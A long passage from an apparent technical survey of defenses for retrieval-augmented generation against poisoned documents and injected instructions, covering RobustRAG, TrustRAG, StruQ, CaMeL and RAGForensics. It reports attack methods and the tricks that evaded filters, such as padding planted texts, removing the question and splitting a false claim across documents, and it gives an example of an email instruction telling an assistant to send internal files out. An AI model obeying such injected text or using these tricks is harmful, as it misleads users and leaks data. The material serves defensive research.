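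OWASP's 2026 edition takes the same approach. HackerDNA reports that it recommends checking for what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent is in danger if it can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the most damaging attacks. EchoLeak depended on all three, so this check would have identified the risk in advance. The museum's chatbot would pass the check because it has no private data to lose, but it would still tell visitors that the car park closes at midnight.

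## RobustRAG and the voting defense taken from training-data poisoning

A defense can limit how much any single text changes the answer, without having to recognize false statements such as the museum review. Researchers first developed this approach for poisoned training data, where it gave classifiers certified robustness.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides a training set into separate parts and trains one classifier on each. The classifiers then vote on each new image, and the label with the most votes becomes the prediction.

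A fixed rule assigns each training example to a part using only that example's content, so adding or removing one example never moves another to a different part. For images, the rule starts from the sum of the pixel values. A poisoned example affects only the classifier trained on its part, so it changes at most one vote, however harmful it is. Altering an existing example counts as removing it and adding a new one, so it can change up to two votes.

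On MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi trained 3,000 classifiers on about 20 images each. A single classifier was 49.5 percent accurate, compared with 93.4 percent for the vote. For half of the test images, the correct result was provably safe against an attacker who inserted or removed up to 509 training images. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, was much harder. With 50 classifiers, the vote was 70.2 percent accurate, and the guarantee for half of the test images covered up to nine such changes. Using more classifiers makes a larger lead in the vote possible but gives each one less data to learn from, and with 1,000 classifiers accuracy fell to 44.5 percent.

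*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by reusing each example in several classifiers. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible if the paper's conjecture is true and the classifiers learn from as little data as possible.

It is hard to see how to apply this voting defense to large language models. Souly and colleagues produced a backdoor with 250 poisoned documents. A guarantee against that many would require a lead of 500 votes, and so at least 500 models, each trained on about a five-hundredth of the text.

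### Certified nearest neighbors

A nearest-neighbor classifier already votes among its stored examples. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) showed that this vote gives the classifier a robustness guarantee without extra training.

Let s_a be the number of votes for the winning label and s_b the number for the runner-up. At worst, a poisoned example takes one vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two. After e poisoned examples, the winner is still ahead if s_a − e > s_b + e, or e < (s_a − s_b)/2. The largest whole number that meets this condition is

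e = ⌈(s_a − s_b)/2⌉ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. For the spam filter with k set to 3, a unanimous vote for spam gives e = 1. One near-copy of the scam email labeled as legitimate can't get it through, but two can. The number of stored examples doesn't appear in the formula, just as the size of the knowledge base made little difference to PoisonedRAG.

A variant in which all examples within a fixed distance vote did much better than Deep Partition Aggregation on MNIST when the attacker could poison 1,000 images. One reason is that altering a stored example corrupts only one vote in this variant instead of two.

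### A vote among ten passages

A RAG system can hold the same kind of vote if the model answers the question separately from each retrieved passage. Suppose seven of ten passages lead to answer A, two lead to answer B, and one doesn't contain an answer. In the worst case, an attacker replaces passages that support A with passages that support B.

| Passages replaced | Votes for A | Votes for B | Result |
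|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | A |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | A |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | A |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | B |

The formula agrees, since (7 − 2)/2 is 2.5, which rounds up to 3, and subtracting 1 leaves 2.

An attacker who can only add documents is weaker than this, because the new documents push out the lowest-ranked ones. If the bottom three passages were the two for B and the one without an answer, A would still lead 7 to 3 after the attacker planted three texts.

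### How RobustRAG combines written answers

Votes are easy to count in a multiple-choice test but harder to count when answers are free text. One passage might produce the answer "Mount Everest" and another "Everest is the highest", and a program that compares them letter by letter would count them as different. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG as the first RAG defense with a proof, and RobustRAG has two ways of handling this problem.

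The keyword version works as follows:

1. The model answers the question from each passage alone, or replies that it doesn't know.
2. A program extracts the informative words and phrases from each answer and counts each one once per answer, so repeating a word doesn't help an attacker.
3. The program discards every keyword that appears in too few answers.
4. The model sees the question again with the remaining keywords, but without any passages, and writes the final answer.

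If ten passages about the museum's car park all produce answers, a keyword has to appear in at least two of those answers to be kept under the standard settings. The false review alone can't meet that threshold for "midnight". But if an honest page says that the car park stays open until midnight on concert nights, the review supplies the second mention. To certify a question, a program therefore lists all such borderline keywords, has the model answer from every combination of them and keeps the worst result. If there are more than 15 borderline keywords, the program stops and counts the question as unprotected.

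The decoding version combines the passages as the model writes. For each new token, the model calculates a separate set of probabilities from each passage, and a program adds them up. A probability can't exceed 1, so one planted passage can change the lead of one token over another by at most 1. If the lead is too small, the program can use the token the model would have chosen without any passages. This version suits longer answers, where a list of keywords loses too much information, but it needs efficient access to the model's probabilities. Xiang and colleagues didn't run it on GPT-3.5 because it would have required too many separate requests.

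### Certified and measured accuracy

Xiang and colleagues retrieved ten Google results per question and assumed that an attacker with full knowledge of the defense could add one passage with any content at any rank. Certified accuracy is the share of questions whose answers are provably correct under those conditions. The table shows results for the keyword version with Llama 2 7B. The first two rows give percentages of correct answers, and the third gives quality scores from 0 to 100 for short biographies. "False passage" refers to a test with a passage in the style of PoisonedRAG.

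| Task | Ordinary RAG, no attack | Ordinary RAG, false passage | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, false passage | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | 61 | 9 | 64 | 64 | 34 |
| Natural Questions | 57 | 33 | 56 | 55 | 31 |
| Biographies | 71.8 | 42.4 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 46.4 |

RealtimeQA's questions are about recent news, and the model got only 2 percent of them right without retrieval, so the defense evidently doesn't depend on what the model learned in training. It also works against injected instructions, because the limit applies whatever the passage contains. With an injected instruction in one passage, accuracy on RealtimeQA was 1 percent for ordinary RAG and 64 percent for RobustRAG.

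For short answers, the certified figures are about half the measured ones. On the questions that make up the difference, the tested attack usually failed, but there is no proof that a stronger one would also fail. This matters because most defense papers don't look for stronger attacks. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems and found that most tested their defenses on general question sets, with attacks that did not adapt to the defense.

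Multiple-choice questions are easier to certify because they need only a plain vote. With Mistral 7B, certified accuracy was 71 percent against one added passage and above 50 percent against three. On RealtimeQA with written answers, certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were malicious.

For ten passages, the keyword version of RobustRAG calls the model eleven times, compared with once for ordinary RAG. In four timing tests with Mistral 7B, RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long. The increase is less than tenfold because each call reads only one passage.

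### DenialRAG and questions that need several passages

DenialRAG plants a passage that explains away the correct answer, which discredits every unpoisoned passage in the same context. In tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues with one planted passage among five, RobustRAG reduced the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 89 to 17 percent for Mistral 7B and from 69 to 15 percent for GPT-5.2.

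The defense also removed most of the differences between attacks. The five attacks in the comparison succeeded on 50 to 89 percent of the Natural Questions set against undefended Mistral 7B, and on 16 to 20 percent against RobustRAG. Because the model reads each passage alone, a passage can't discredit the others, and a clever explanation gets one vote, just as a bare assertion does.

RobustRAG did worse on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several texts. Averaged over six models, DenialRAG still succeeded on 30.5 percent of these questions, compared with 13.7 percent on Natural Questions and 9.8 percent on MS-MARCO. This is probably because no genuine passage answers a HotpotQA question completely. The model replies to each one that it doesn't know, which leaves few answers to outvote the complete one in the planted passage.

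Isolating passages also makes RobustRAG worse at answering honest questions that depend on more than one document. For example, if one page says that the museum has switched to its summer timetable and another gives the summer closing times, a visitor needs both to know when the museum closes. (Isolation should also stop InceptionRAG, which splits a lie across two documents, though Zhurekbay and colleagues didn't test this.) Xiang and colleagues restricted their tests to questions that a single passage can answer. For other questions, they suggest splitting each one into simpler questions and applying RobustRAG to each of those.

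A system can also read passages in small groups. On RealtimeQA with Mistral 7B, the decoding version lost 7 points of accuracy without an attack, and reading passages in groups of three eliminated this loss. But ten passages then provide only four votes, so the system can guarantee fewer answers.

### ReliabilityRAG

Two later defenses keep the vote but are designed to preserve more information. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the vote only to decide which passages to trust. Three of RobustRAG's designers also worked on it.

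The model again answers from each passage alone, and the system drops passages that produce no answer. A smaller model then compares the answers in pairs and marks those that contradict each other. The system looks for the largest set of passages without a contradiction and breaks ties in favor of higher-ranked passages. The model then reads the chosen passages together and writes its answer. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten passages, one of which contained an injected instruction and ranked either first or last.

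| Method | Natural Questions: no attack / first / last | Biographies: no attack / first / last |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 66.6 / 31.2 / 41.0 | 81.0 / 65.6 / 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4 / 57.6 / 59.4 | 61.2 / 60.4 / 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 / 59.6 / 65.4 | 80.1 / 77.9 / 79.0 |

The biography scores improve most, since the model reads whole passages instead of keywords. ReliabilityRAG would probably still struggle with HotpotQA, because it may start by dropping a passage that contains half of the answer.

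Its guarantee is also weaker than RobustRAG's, because it depends on the model that checks for contradictions. If that model never made a mistake and honest passages never disagreed, the system would pick out exactly the honest ones whenever they were in the majority. The more realistic theorem allows errors but requires that at most a fifth of the passages be malicious. It also limits how often the checker may report a contradiction between two honest answers, to about 6 percent with eight honest passages and less as the number grows. The checker that Shen and colleagues used is about 91 percent accurate on a standard test and 70 percent on a deliberately difficult one. Comparing short answers may be easier, but the guarantee still may not hold in practice.

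For longer lists, the system draws 20 random pairs of passages, favoring high ranks, and compares the resulting answers. In the tests with 50 passages, each rank was 10 percent less likely to be drawn than the one above it, so the last passage had only about a 2 percent chance of being read. The good results against attacks at rank 50 are therefore due more to this weighting by rank than to the vote.

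Relying on rank makes sense for web search because search engines have fought manipulation for decades. In a private collection, rank usually measures only how closely a text resembles the question, and PoisonedRAG's texts are written to rank first. Xiang and colleagues decided not to rely on rank because attackers can manipulate it.

### PRA-RAG

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the repeated model calls by voting among embeddings. It forms every subset of n passages from the K retrieved and represents each subset as a vector. It then picks the subset whose vector has more than half of the other vectors most tightly clustered around it, and gives the model a weighted average of the passages in that subset.

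With at most ε planted passages, the method requires that subsets without any of them be in the majority:

C(K − ε, n) > ½ C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. Ten passages form 45 pairs. With two planted passages, 28 pairs are clean, which is a majority. With three, only 21 are. Larger subsets tolerate less, since two planted passages already leave just 56 of 120 groups of three clean.

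On MS-MARCO, with 20 percent of the retrieved passages poisoned, the system was 71 percent accurate and the attack succeeded 1 percent of the time. But the proof only limits how far planted passages can move the averaged vector, and doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In the museum example, the false review and the official notice have similar vectors because both are about when the car park closes, so a small shift could be enough to change the answer. Tan and colleagues say they don't assume a strict separation between clean and poisoned passages, but their argument that the chosen subset stays among the clean ones relies on a separability assumption.

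### The honest-majority assumption

All three defenses need honest passages to outnumber planted ones, and RobustRAG also needs the honest passages to be useful. Xiang and colleagues argue that any method would need this majority, since even a person couldn't find the right answer if most of the relevant sources were false and they knew nothing else about the subject.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that for most questions in the Natural Questions dataset, only one of the top five retrieved texts contains the correct answer. A single planted text then ties the vote at 1 to 1. This scarcity of useful passages probably explains much of why RobustRAG could certify only about a third of its short answers, even with ten Google results and one malicious passage.

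In a data void, the model may answer "I don't know" for every passage except the planted one, whose answer then wins with the only vote.

Attackers can also supply the majority themselves. If ten retrieved passages all agree, a majority vote can withstand at most four replacements. The Fudan researchers bought 13 posts for $14. A vote counts such posts as independent sources, so they can outvote the genuine passages if a search engine returns enough of them.

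Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, describe a small collection where this happens quickly. Their system directs military drones and robots using 60 written rules and retrieves three for each command. One planted rule reached the model for 17 of 20 test commands. With five planted rules, an average of 2.65 of the three retrieved rules were false. They say repeated model calls would be too slow for such a system. A vote might not make sense there anyway, because the three rules often apply to different questions.

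A majority of honest pages can also be wrong. Suppose the museum extends its parking hours to 10 p.m., and seven travel sites still give the old time. The new official notice loses by seven votes to one. A model given all the pages together could identify the notice as newer, but RobustRAG generates an answer from each page separately and can't make that comparison. The same limitation protects it from CorruptRAG, whose planted text falsely calls the correct answer outdated. RobustRAG ignores such claims whether or not they are true, which is a drawback when retrieval is meant to supply newer facts.

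### How well the idea carried over

The central argument carried over from training-data poisoning almost unchanged. Each document affects only one vote, so a large enough lead guarantees that a given number of planted documents can't change the result. Voting in RAG most resembles the nearest-neighbor version, because both happen when the question arrives and use only the selected examples. It is also easier to use than Deep Partition Aggregation, because the operator can add it to an existing model and change the collection without retraining.

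The main weakness of the voting defense in RAG is that it has fewer voters. Levine and Feizi could create 3,000 by dividing the training data more finely, and classifiers that were wrong half the time still produced an accurate vote. A RAG system is limited to the sources that exist, which may be few for a question about a museum's parking hours. Xiang and colleagues also found that retrieving more than ten passages brought smaller gains, since lower-ranked passages tend to add little. The guarantee therefore often covers one or two planted documents, whereas on MNIST it covered hundreds of images.

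Neither version can guarantee that the attacker stays within the limit. Whoever controls access to the collection or the search results has to enforce it. Giving one vote to each website rather than to each passage might improve the defense. The 13 purchased posts would then have had at most five votes, one for each platform. But honest posts on those platforms would share a vote with the planted ones.

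## TrustRAG and StruQ, two ways of screening what the model reads

RobustRAG uses every retrieved text but limits how much any one can change the answer. Other defenses try to remove harmful texts or stop the model from obeying them. TrustRAG looks for suspicious groups among the retrieved texts, much as older filters look for poisoned examples in a training set. StruQ, which comes from research on prompt injection, trains the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text.

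### Perplexity, paraphrasing and duplicates

Zou and colleagues tried three simpler defenses against PoisonedRAG. A perplexity filter discards texts with unpredictable wording. Paraphrasing rewords the user's question before the search, so a planted text that opens with the original wording may rank lower. A duplicate filter deletes repeated texts. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), which presents the later filter RAGDefender, describes the first two as ineffective against PoisonedRAG.

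Other groups have found similar results. In the 2025 benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62 percent of Natural Questions (NQ) targets without a defense, 62 percent with paraphrasing and 60 percent with a perplexity filter. Paraphrasing doesn't help because a reworded question keeps its meaning, so its vector hardly changes. The perplexity filter barely helps because a language model wrote the false claims, so they read as smoothly as honest text.

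*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) found that perplexity filtering worked better on the jumbled openings that HotFlip produces. In the benchmark, however, the filter reduced the success rate of the white-box version of PoisonedRAG only from 64 to 63 percent.

In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) ran such filters on the passages that Zou and colleagues released. The perplexity filter missed all of them. A filter for exact and near copies missed 68 percent, and 99 percent after the researchers deleted the question from the start of each passage. The passages apparently looked like copies mostly because they shared the question.

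They also surveyed 21 published evaluations of defenses and found that at least eight used planted texts containing the target question. A filter can do well on such a test just by detecting the question. One published filter, which checks how predictable each text is and how closely it matches the question, missed 19 percent of the planted texts with the question and 76 percent of those without it. The retriever still returned 93 percent of the texts without the question, so an attacker would lose little by leaving it out. Twelve of the 21 evaluations didn't report how many legitimate texts the defense discarded in normal use.

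### Why training-data filters need more than five texts

Two well-known filters for training data rely on poisoned examples resembling one another inside the trained model. Activation clustering records the model's internal activity as a vector for each example with a given label, then uses these vectors to split the examples into two groups. The poisoned examples tend to fall into the smaller group because the model gives them the label for a different reason. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which the vectors vary most and removes the examples that lie furthest along it.

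*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that defenses from traditional machine learning don't apply directly to RAG. One reason is that a filter between the retriever and the model usually gets only five or ten texts, while a training-data filter may compare thousands of examples with the same label. Clustering depends on similarities between pairs, and 250 poisoned examples form 31,125 pairs, while five planted texts form ten and a single planted text forms none.

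A single planted text can still stand out by being unlike the rest, but genuine texts can too. Among the museum's four texts, the history of the grain store differs most from the others, while the false review closely resembles the official notice.

Kumar and Sahaym ran into the shortage of data when they rebuilt DRS, a filter for whole knowledge bases that works somewhat like spectral signatures. DRS learns the directions in which the vectors of clean texts hardly vary, then flags any text whose vector deviates along them. The vectors had 384 numbers each, but the first version of the filter learned from only 199 texts, too few to tell which directions mattered. It blocked 94.5 percent of clean medical texts instead of the intended 1 percent. With enough texts, the rate fell to 3.5 percent, though DRS still missed 70 percent of planted texts. Five retrieved texts can differ from one another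 along at most four directions, so a filter of this kind can't learn what is normal from them alone.

Filtering mistakes also do more harm in retrieval. Removing a few hundred honest examples from a large training set usually does little harm, but if a filter discards one of five retrieved texts, that text may be the only one with the answer.

### How TrustRAG works

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the retrieved texts into two groups according to their vectors, because the texts PoisonedRAG plants for a question are so alike. K-means always produces two groups, even when none of the texts are planted, so TrustRAG removes a group only if its members are unusually similar, with a default cutoff of 0.88. It also compares the texts' wording so that it can keep a legitimate text that was grouped with a planted one.

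When Zhou and colleagues plotted the vectors, several planted texts formed a tight cluster, but a single planted text sat among the clean ones. The first stage therefore leaves lone texts for a second stage. There, the model writes a passage about the question from memory. It then groups statements that agree across this passage and the remaining texts, and drops those that conflict or seem irrelevant. Finally, it compares an answer from memory with an answer from the texts and picks the one it rates as more reliable. The procedure takes about twice as long as ordinary RAG.

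The table shows PoisonedRAG's success rates on NQ with Llama 3.1 8B, in percent.

| Planted texts among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 73 | 93 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| First stage only | 50 | 2 | 3 | 19 | 6 |
| Both stages | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Planting a second text raises an attacker's success rate from 73 to 93 percent when there is no defense, but lowers it from 50 to 2 percent when the first stage is the only defense.

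With both stages, the system answered 83 percent of the questions correctly when all five texts were planted. The correct answers must have come from what the model learned in training, because no retrieved text contained them. The same model scored 70 percent without retrieval, so having it write out relevant information before answering may help. But this would not help a museum visitor who asks about the car park's hours, which the model did not learn in training.

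### Honest texts that agree

Clean texts about the same event also resemble one another, and TrustRAG can mistake them for an attack. *CamoDocs* (2026) tested this on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events, which a model can answer only by using the documents. Without any attack, TrustRAG removed 91 percent of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.1 to 5.8 percent. Kumar and Sahaym's version of the clustering stage also discarded two-thirds of the clean texts in a financial collection.

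High removal rates for planted texts can also be misleading, because the filter may leave the model nothing to read. Kumar and Sahaym ran the released TrustRAG code on 100 NQ questions, each with five planted texts in the collection. The clustering stage removed 99 percent of the planted texts that the retriever returned. But all five retrieved texts were planted for 86 questions, and the filter left nothing for 84 questions. This is better than passing on five planted texts, but the system then has to answer from memory or not at all, which defeats the purpose of retrieval.

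An attacker can also make planted texts less alike. In a medical collection, the clustering stage at first caught every planted text. Kumar and Sahaym then padded each text to a normal length with sentences from legitimate documents, and the stage missed 78 percent of them. The retriever still returned 84 percent of the padded texts. When Zhou and colleagues varied the style and reasoning of the planted texts, attacks succeeded less than 10 percent of the time, but they tested both stages together, so the check against the model's memory may have caught texts that the clustering missed.

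### Checking one text at a time

If a lone text has no group, a filter has to judge it by itself. FilterRAG, which Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) present in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, does this by counting words. A small model reads the question with one text and drafts an answer. The filter then calculates

density = (words in the text that match the question or the draft answer) / (different words in the text)

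and discards texts above a cutoff. A planted text has to match the question and state the false answer, so it tends to be dense, while a long encyclopedia passage spends most of its words on other things.

The museum example shows that this filter can't distinguish short, direct, honest answers from poison. The false review, "The museum's car park now closes at midnight", has eight different words, six of which match the question or the answer, for a density of 0.75. The official notice, "The car park closes at 8 p.m.", has seven, six of which match, for a density of 0.86. Any cutoff that removes the false review therefore also removes the official notice.

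Another approach is to see what happens when a text is missing. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, have the model answer with all the retrieved texts and then again with each one left out. Each text i gets the score

A_i = (1 − s_i) + λ max(0, ΔH_i)

where s_i is the similarity between the answers with and without the text, ΔH_i is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the text is gone, and λ is a weight, set to 0.5. The system removes the text with the highest score. The second term is there because removing an important honest text also changes the answer, but should leave the model less certain.

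The filter cut the attack success rate to zero on false passages that the researchers generated themselves. These attacks were fairly weak, since further training of the retriever had alone reduced success to 7 percent when a tenth of the data was poisoned. The filter needs six model calls for five texts, and Kumar and colleagues did not test it on PoisonedRAG. The filter should have the opposite weakness to TrustRAG's clustering. If five planted texts agree, leaving out any one changes nothing, so none gets a high score.

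*RevPRAG* (2024) comes closest to activation clustering because it examines the model's internal activity as it answers. The researchers plant documents made with PoisonedRAG and two other methods, record the activity behind the resulting answers, and train a detector to tell poisoned answers from normal ones. The detector is trained on a large set of earlier answers, up to 1,500 target questions per dataset by Kumar and Sahaym's count, so it doesn't have to find a pattern among five texts. Slocum and colleagues give some reason to expect such a pattern, having found that plausible false facts in a prompt remained distinguishable from true ones inside the model. But as Edemacu and colleagues point out, a defender needs access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models usually don't give. The detector may also miss attacks unlike those it was trained on.

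RAGPart and RAGMask work earlier, in the retriever. RAGPart adapts Deep Partition Aggregation by dividing each document, rather than a training set, into fragments. It gives each fragment its own vector, averages the vectors in every combination of a fixed number of fragments, and runs a search with each set of averages. The documents that appear most often in the results go to the model. With three fragments combined in pairs, one poisoned fragment affects two of the three averages, so a plain majority vote would not be enough. The defense relies on averaging to weaken that fragment's influence. It also loses the original method's guarantee because it returns several documents instead of one winner.

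RAGMask hides short stretches of a document one at a time and measures how far the document's similarity to the question falls. It deletes the stretches that make a large difference, then ranks the documents again.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both defenses on NQ and a financial collection, with four retrievers and four kinds of attack. They report that both consistently made attacks less successful while preserving most of the retriever's usefulness. But their attacker adds text to documents unrelated to the question to get them retrieved, and an attack counts as successful if the retriever returns one. This makes the attacks easier to defend against, because only the added text connects the document to the question. The museum review is entirely about the car park, so it has no unrelated fragments to dilute its relevance.

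InceptionRAG puts the two halves of a false claim in separate documents, which can defeat filters that examine each text on its own. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report that it succeeded on 72 percent of NQ questions against a filter that looks for texts receiving unusual amounts of the model's attention, while earlier attacks succeeded on at most 17 percent.

### Five planted texts and one

Zhang, Xin and colleagues compared thirteen attacks and seven defenses, with GPT-4o-mini as the main model. Besides those already described, the defenses include InstructRAG, which prompts the model to examine retrieved texts critically, and AstuteRAG, which has the model reconcile the texts with its own knowledge. A check for texts with unusually long vectors helped as little as the perplexity filter. The table gives success rates on NQ for five of the attacks, in percent. The jamming text is meant to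 make the system refuse to answer, and AgentPoison does the same for questions that contain a trigger.

| Attack | No defense | Paraphrasing | Perplexity | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62 | 62 | 60 | 57 | 58 | 5 |
| Injected instruction | 94 | 93 | 94 | 41 | 42 | 3 |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 88 | 83 | 89 | 62 | 69 | 4 |
| Jamming text | 87 | 97 | 88 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
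| AgentPoison | 99 | 48 | 100 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

InstructRAG and AstuteRAG stopped the refusals almost completely but did little to prevent the false answers caused by PoisonedRAG. Text planted to cause a refusal doesn't supply a competing answer, so once the model ignores it, the model can answer the question.

TrustRAG appears to stop every attack in the benchmark, but the benchmark planted several texts per question, and clustering works well under those conditions. TrustRAG's clustering stage removes even the injected instruction, because it is repetitive and not because it is an instruction. The benchmark's retrieval score, F1, can't exceed 0.33 if only one of five retrieved texts is planted, and most of the attacks scored above 0.75. Even CorruptRAG, which was designed to work with one text, scored 0.95 in its rewritten version.

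Zhurekbay and colleagues tested the same defenses against a single planted text per question. The next table shows their NQ results in percent, averaged over six models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.2.

| Attack | No defense | Paraphrasing | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 54.5 | 49.2 | 28.5 | 31.8 | 49.0 |
| AuthChain | 69.3 | 65.2 | 39.2 | 40.7 | 41.7 |
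| Injected instruction | 71.7 | 74.0 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 61.3 |
| CorruptRAG | 74.5 | 70.3 | 39.2 | 38.2 | 60.5 |
| DenialRAG | 78.2 | 66.2 | 46.3 | 50.0 | 42.3 |

TrustRAG went from stopping nearly every attack to letting 42 to 61 percent succeed. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that comparing texts with the model's memory may fail when the planted text explains the conflict away. Their figures only partly fit this, because TrustRAG worked better against DenialRAG, which explains the conflict away, than against PoisonedRAG, which doesn't. DenialRAG may make the conflict easier for the model to find because it names the correct answer and denies it.

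The results also conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues, who reported that TrustRAG cut the attack's success rate from 73 to 9 percent with Llama 3.1 8B and one PoisonedRAG text. In the tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, the rate fell only from 56 to 47 percent, close to what the clustering stage alone achieved in the original paper. The second stage seems to have done much less in the later tests, perhaps because the prompts or scoring differed.

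The averages combine very different results from different models. AstuteRAG reduced DenialRAG's success on NQ from 69 to 8 percent with GPT-5.2, but only from 79 to 68 percent with GPT-5-mini, and DeepSeek-V4-flash did slightly worse with it than without. With InstructRAG, the attack still succeeded 19 percent of the time against GPT-5.2 and 86 percent against Mistral 7B. A defense that asks the model to be critical depends on how well that model can judge and whether it knows the answer. The test questions probably favor such defenses, since the system could answer all of them when it wasn't under attack.

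### Separating instructions from data

*StruQ* (2024) proposes structured queries, which keep instructions and data apart. A program in front of the model puts the developer's prompt in one marked field and the retrieved material in another. It also strips out anything in the material that imitates the markers, so that an attacker can't fake a prompt. StruQ also modifies the training that teaches the model to follow instructions, so that some examples contain an instruction in the data field and the correct response ignores it.

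StruQ resisted a wide range of injected instructions written by people, including some written with the defense in mind, and the model stayed nearly as useful. It also improved security against instructions that a program had optimized to get past it, but didn't fully protect the model. This is a common limit of training, which reduces the chance that a model will follow injected instructions but doesn't eliminate it.

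CaMeL aims for firmer protection by preventing the model that reads untrusted text from acting on it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as an example of a two-model design. The first model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The second extracts information from the retrieved texts but can't call tools or change the plan. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the system labels each piece of data with its origin and checks every tool call against rules before running it.

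Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarize this week's email, and one message contains an instruction to send internal files to an outsider. The plan is already set: fetch the messages, summarize them and show the result. The second model may treat the instruction as genuine, but it cannot add a step. On AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents that encounter planted instructions, CaMeL was much more secure than several simpler defenses, with a modest loss of usefulness. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that strong guarantees about information flow are difficult because CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted but still flexible form of Python. It recommends a purpose-built language instead.

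Neither design stops the museum's false review, which contains no instruction. StruQ's model would use it as data. CaMeL's plan would be to search the collection, extract the closing time and show it to the visitor. The second model would extract "midnight", and no rule would block it, because the visitor asked for the closing time.

CaMeL can limit the damage when a false fact leads to an action. If an agent pays invoices and a planted document contains a false account number, a rule could require the user's approval for any payment to an account number that came from an untrusted source. CaMeL could apply this rule because it tracks where the number came from, but it still wouldn't detect that the number was wrong.

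### Which reading predicted the results

The idea behind TrustRAG's first stage came from treating planted documents as poisoned training data. This comparison correctly predicted that the stage would work against several similar texts but fail against a single one, because filters for training data detect groups of similar examples, and RAG attackers often need only one text. It did not predict the damage to honest retrieval. A tight cluster of near-identical examples is suspicious in a training set, but users hope to find several sources that agree on the answer to their question.

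The evasion reading was more useful for understanding the filters that examine single texts. Research on adversarial examples has repeatedly found that detectors learn the quirks of known attacks, so small changes to an attack get past them. Deleting the opening question, padding a text and splitting a claim in two were all small changes that got past filters. The evasion reading also suggests that robustness depends on the model, which fits the results for AstuteRAG and InstructRAG.

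Classifying the attack as prompt injection led to the correct prediction that StruQ and CaMeL would block planted instructions but not false facts. The benchmark's injected instruction is a partial exception to this division, because TrustRAG removed it without detecting that it was an instruction.

None of the three readings offers a filter for a single fluent statement about something the model never learned, such as the museum's parking hours. The only useful clue is who wrote the statement. CaMeL already labels data with its source to decide which actions to allow, and a RAG system could use the same labels to choose between conflicting parking hours.

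## RAGForensics and the removal of planted documents

Some false texts will get past every filter, and the operator may learn of one only when a user complains about an answer. The operator then has to find the document that caused the answer and undo its effects. Both tasks are usually much easier in a knowledge base than in a trained model, but deleting the document doesn't always undo all of its effects.

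### From a complaint to the texts behind it

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* presents RAGForensics, which starts from a question and the wrong answer that a user has reported, for instance through a feedback button. It has four steps:

1. The system's own retriever fetches the top k texts for the question.
2. A language model reads each text separately and judges whether it tries to lead a reader to the reported answer. The prompt tells the model to disregard its own knowledge and whether the answer is correct.
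3. The program removes the texts that the model blames and runs the search again.
4. It stops once the model has cleared k texts.

If five planted texts fill the top five, RAGForensics flags all of them in the first round and clears the next five in the second, for a total of ten judgments. It repeats the search because an attacker may have planted more texts than the retriever returns at once. The method worked about equally well with 5 to 40 planted texts per question, and it doesn't need access to the internals of the retriever or the model.

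The filters had no information showing that the museum's car park doesn't close at midnight. RAGForensics gets this information from the user's complaint, so the model only has to identify the review that gives midnight as the closing time. The method can therefore find a single fluent but false document about something the model never learned, provided that somebody reports the error.

The researchers tested RAGForensics on both versions of PoisonedRAG and on injected instructions, with 50 successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset. GPT-4o-mini both wrote the answers and classified the texts. It classified 97.4 to 99.6 percent of texts correctly, wrongly flagging at most 2.7 percent of the clean ones and missing at most 3.2 percent of the planted ones. A simpler method, asking the model which texts it had used for its answer, missed 17 to 33 percent of PoisonedRAG's texts.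 The researchers also tried to evade detection by adding to the planted texts either the correct answer or a sentence claiming that the text leads to the correct answer, but accuracy stayed above 96 percent.

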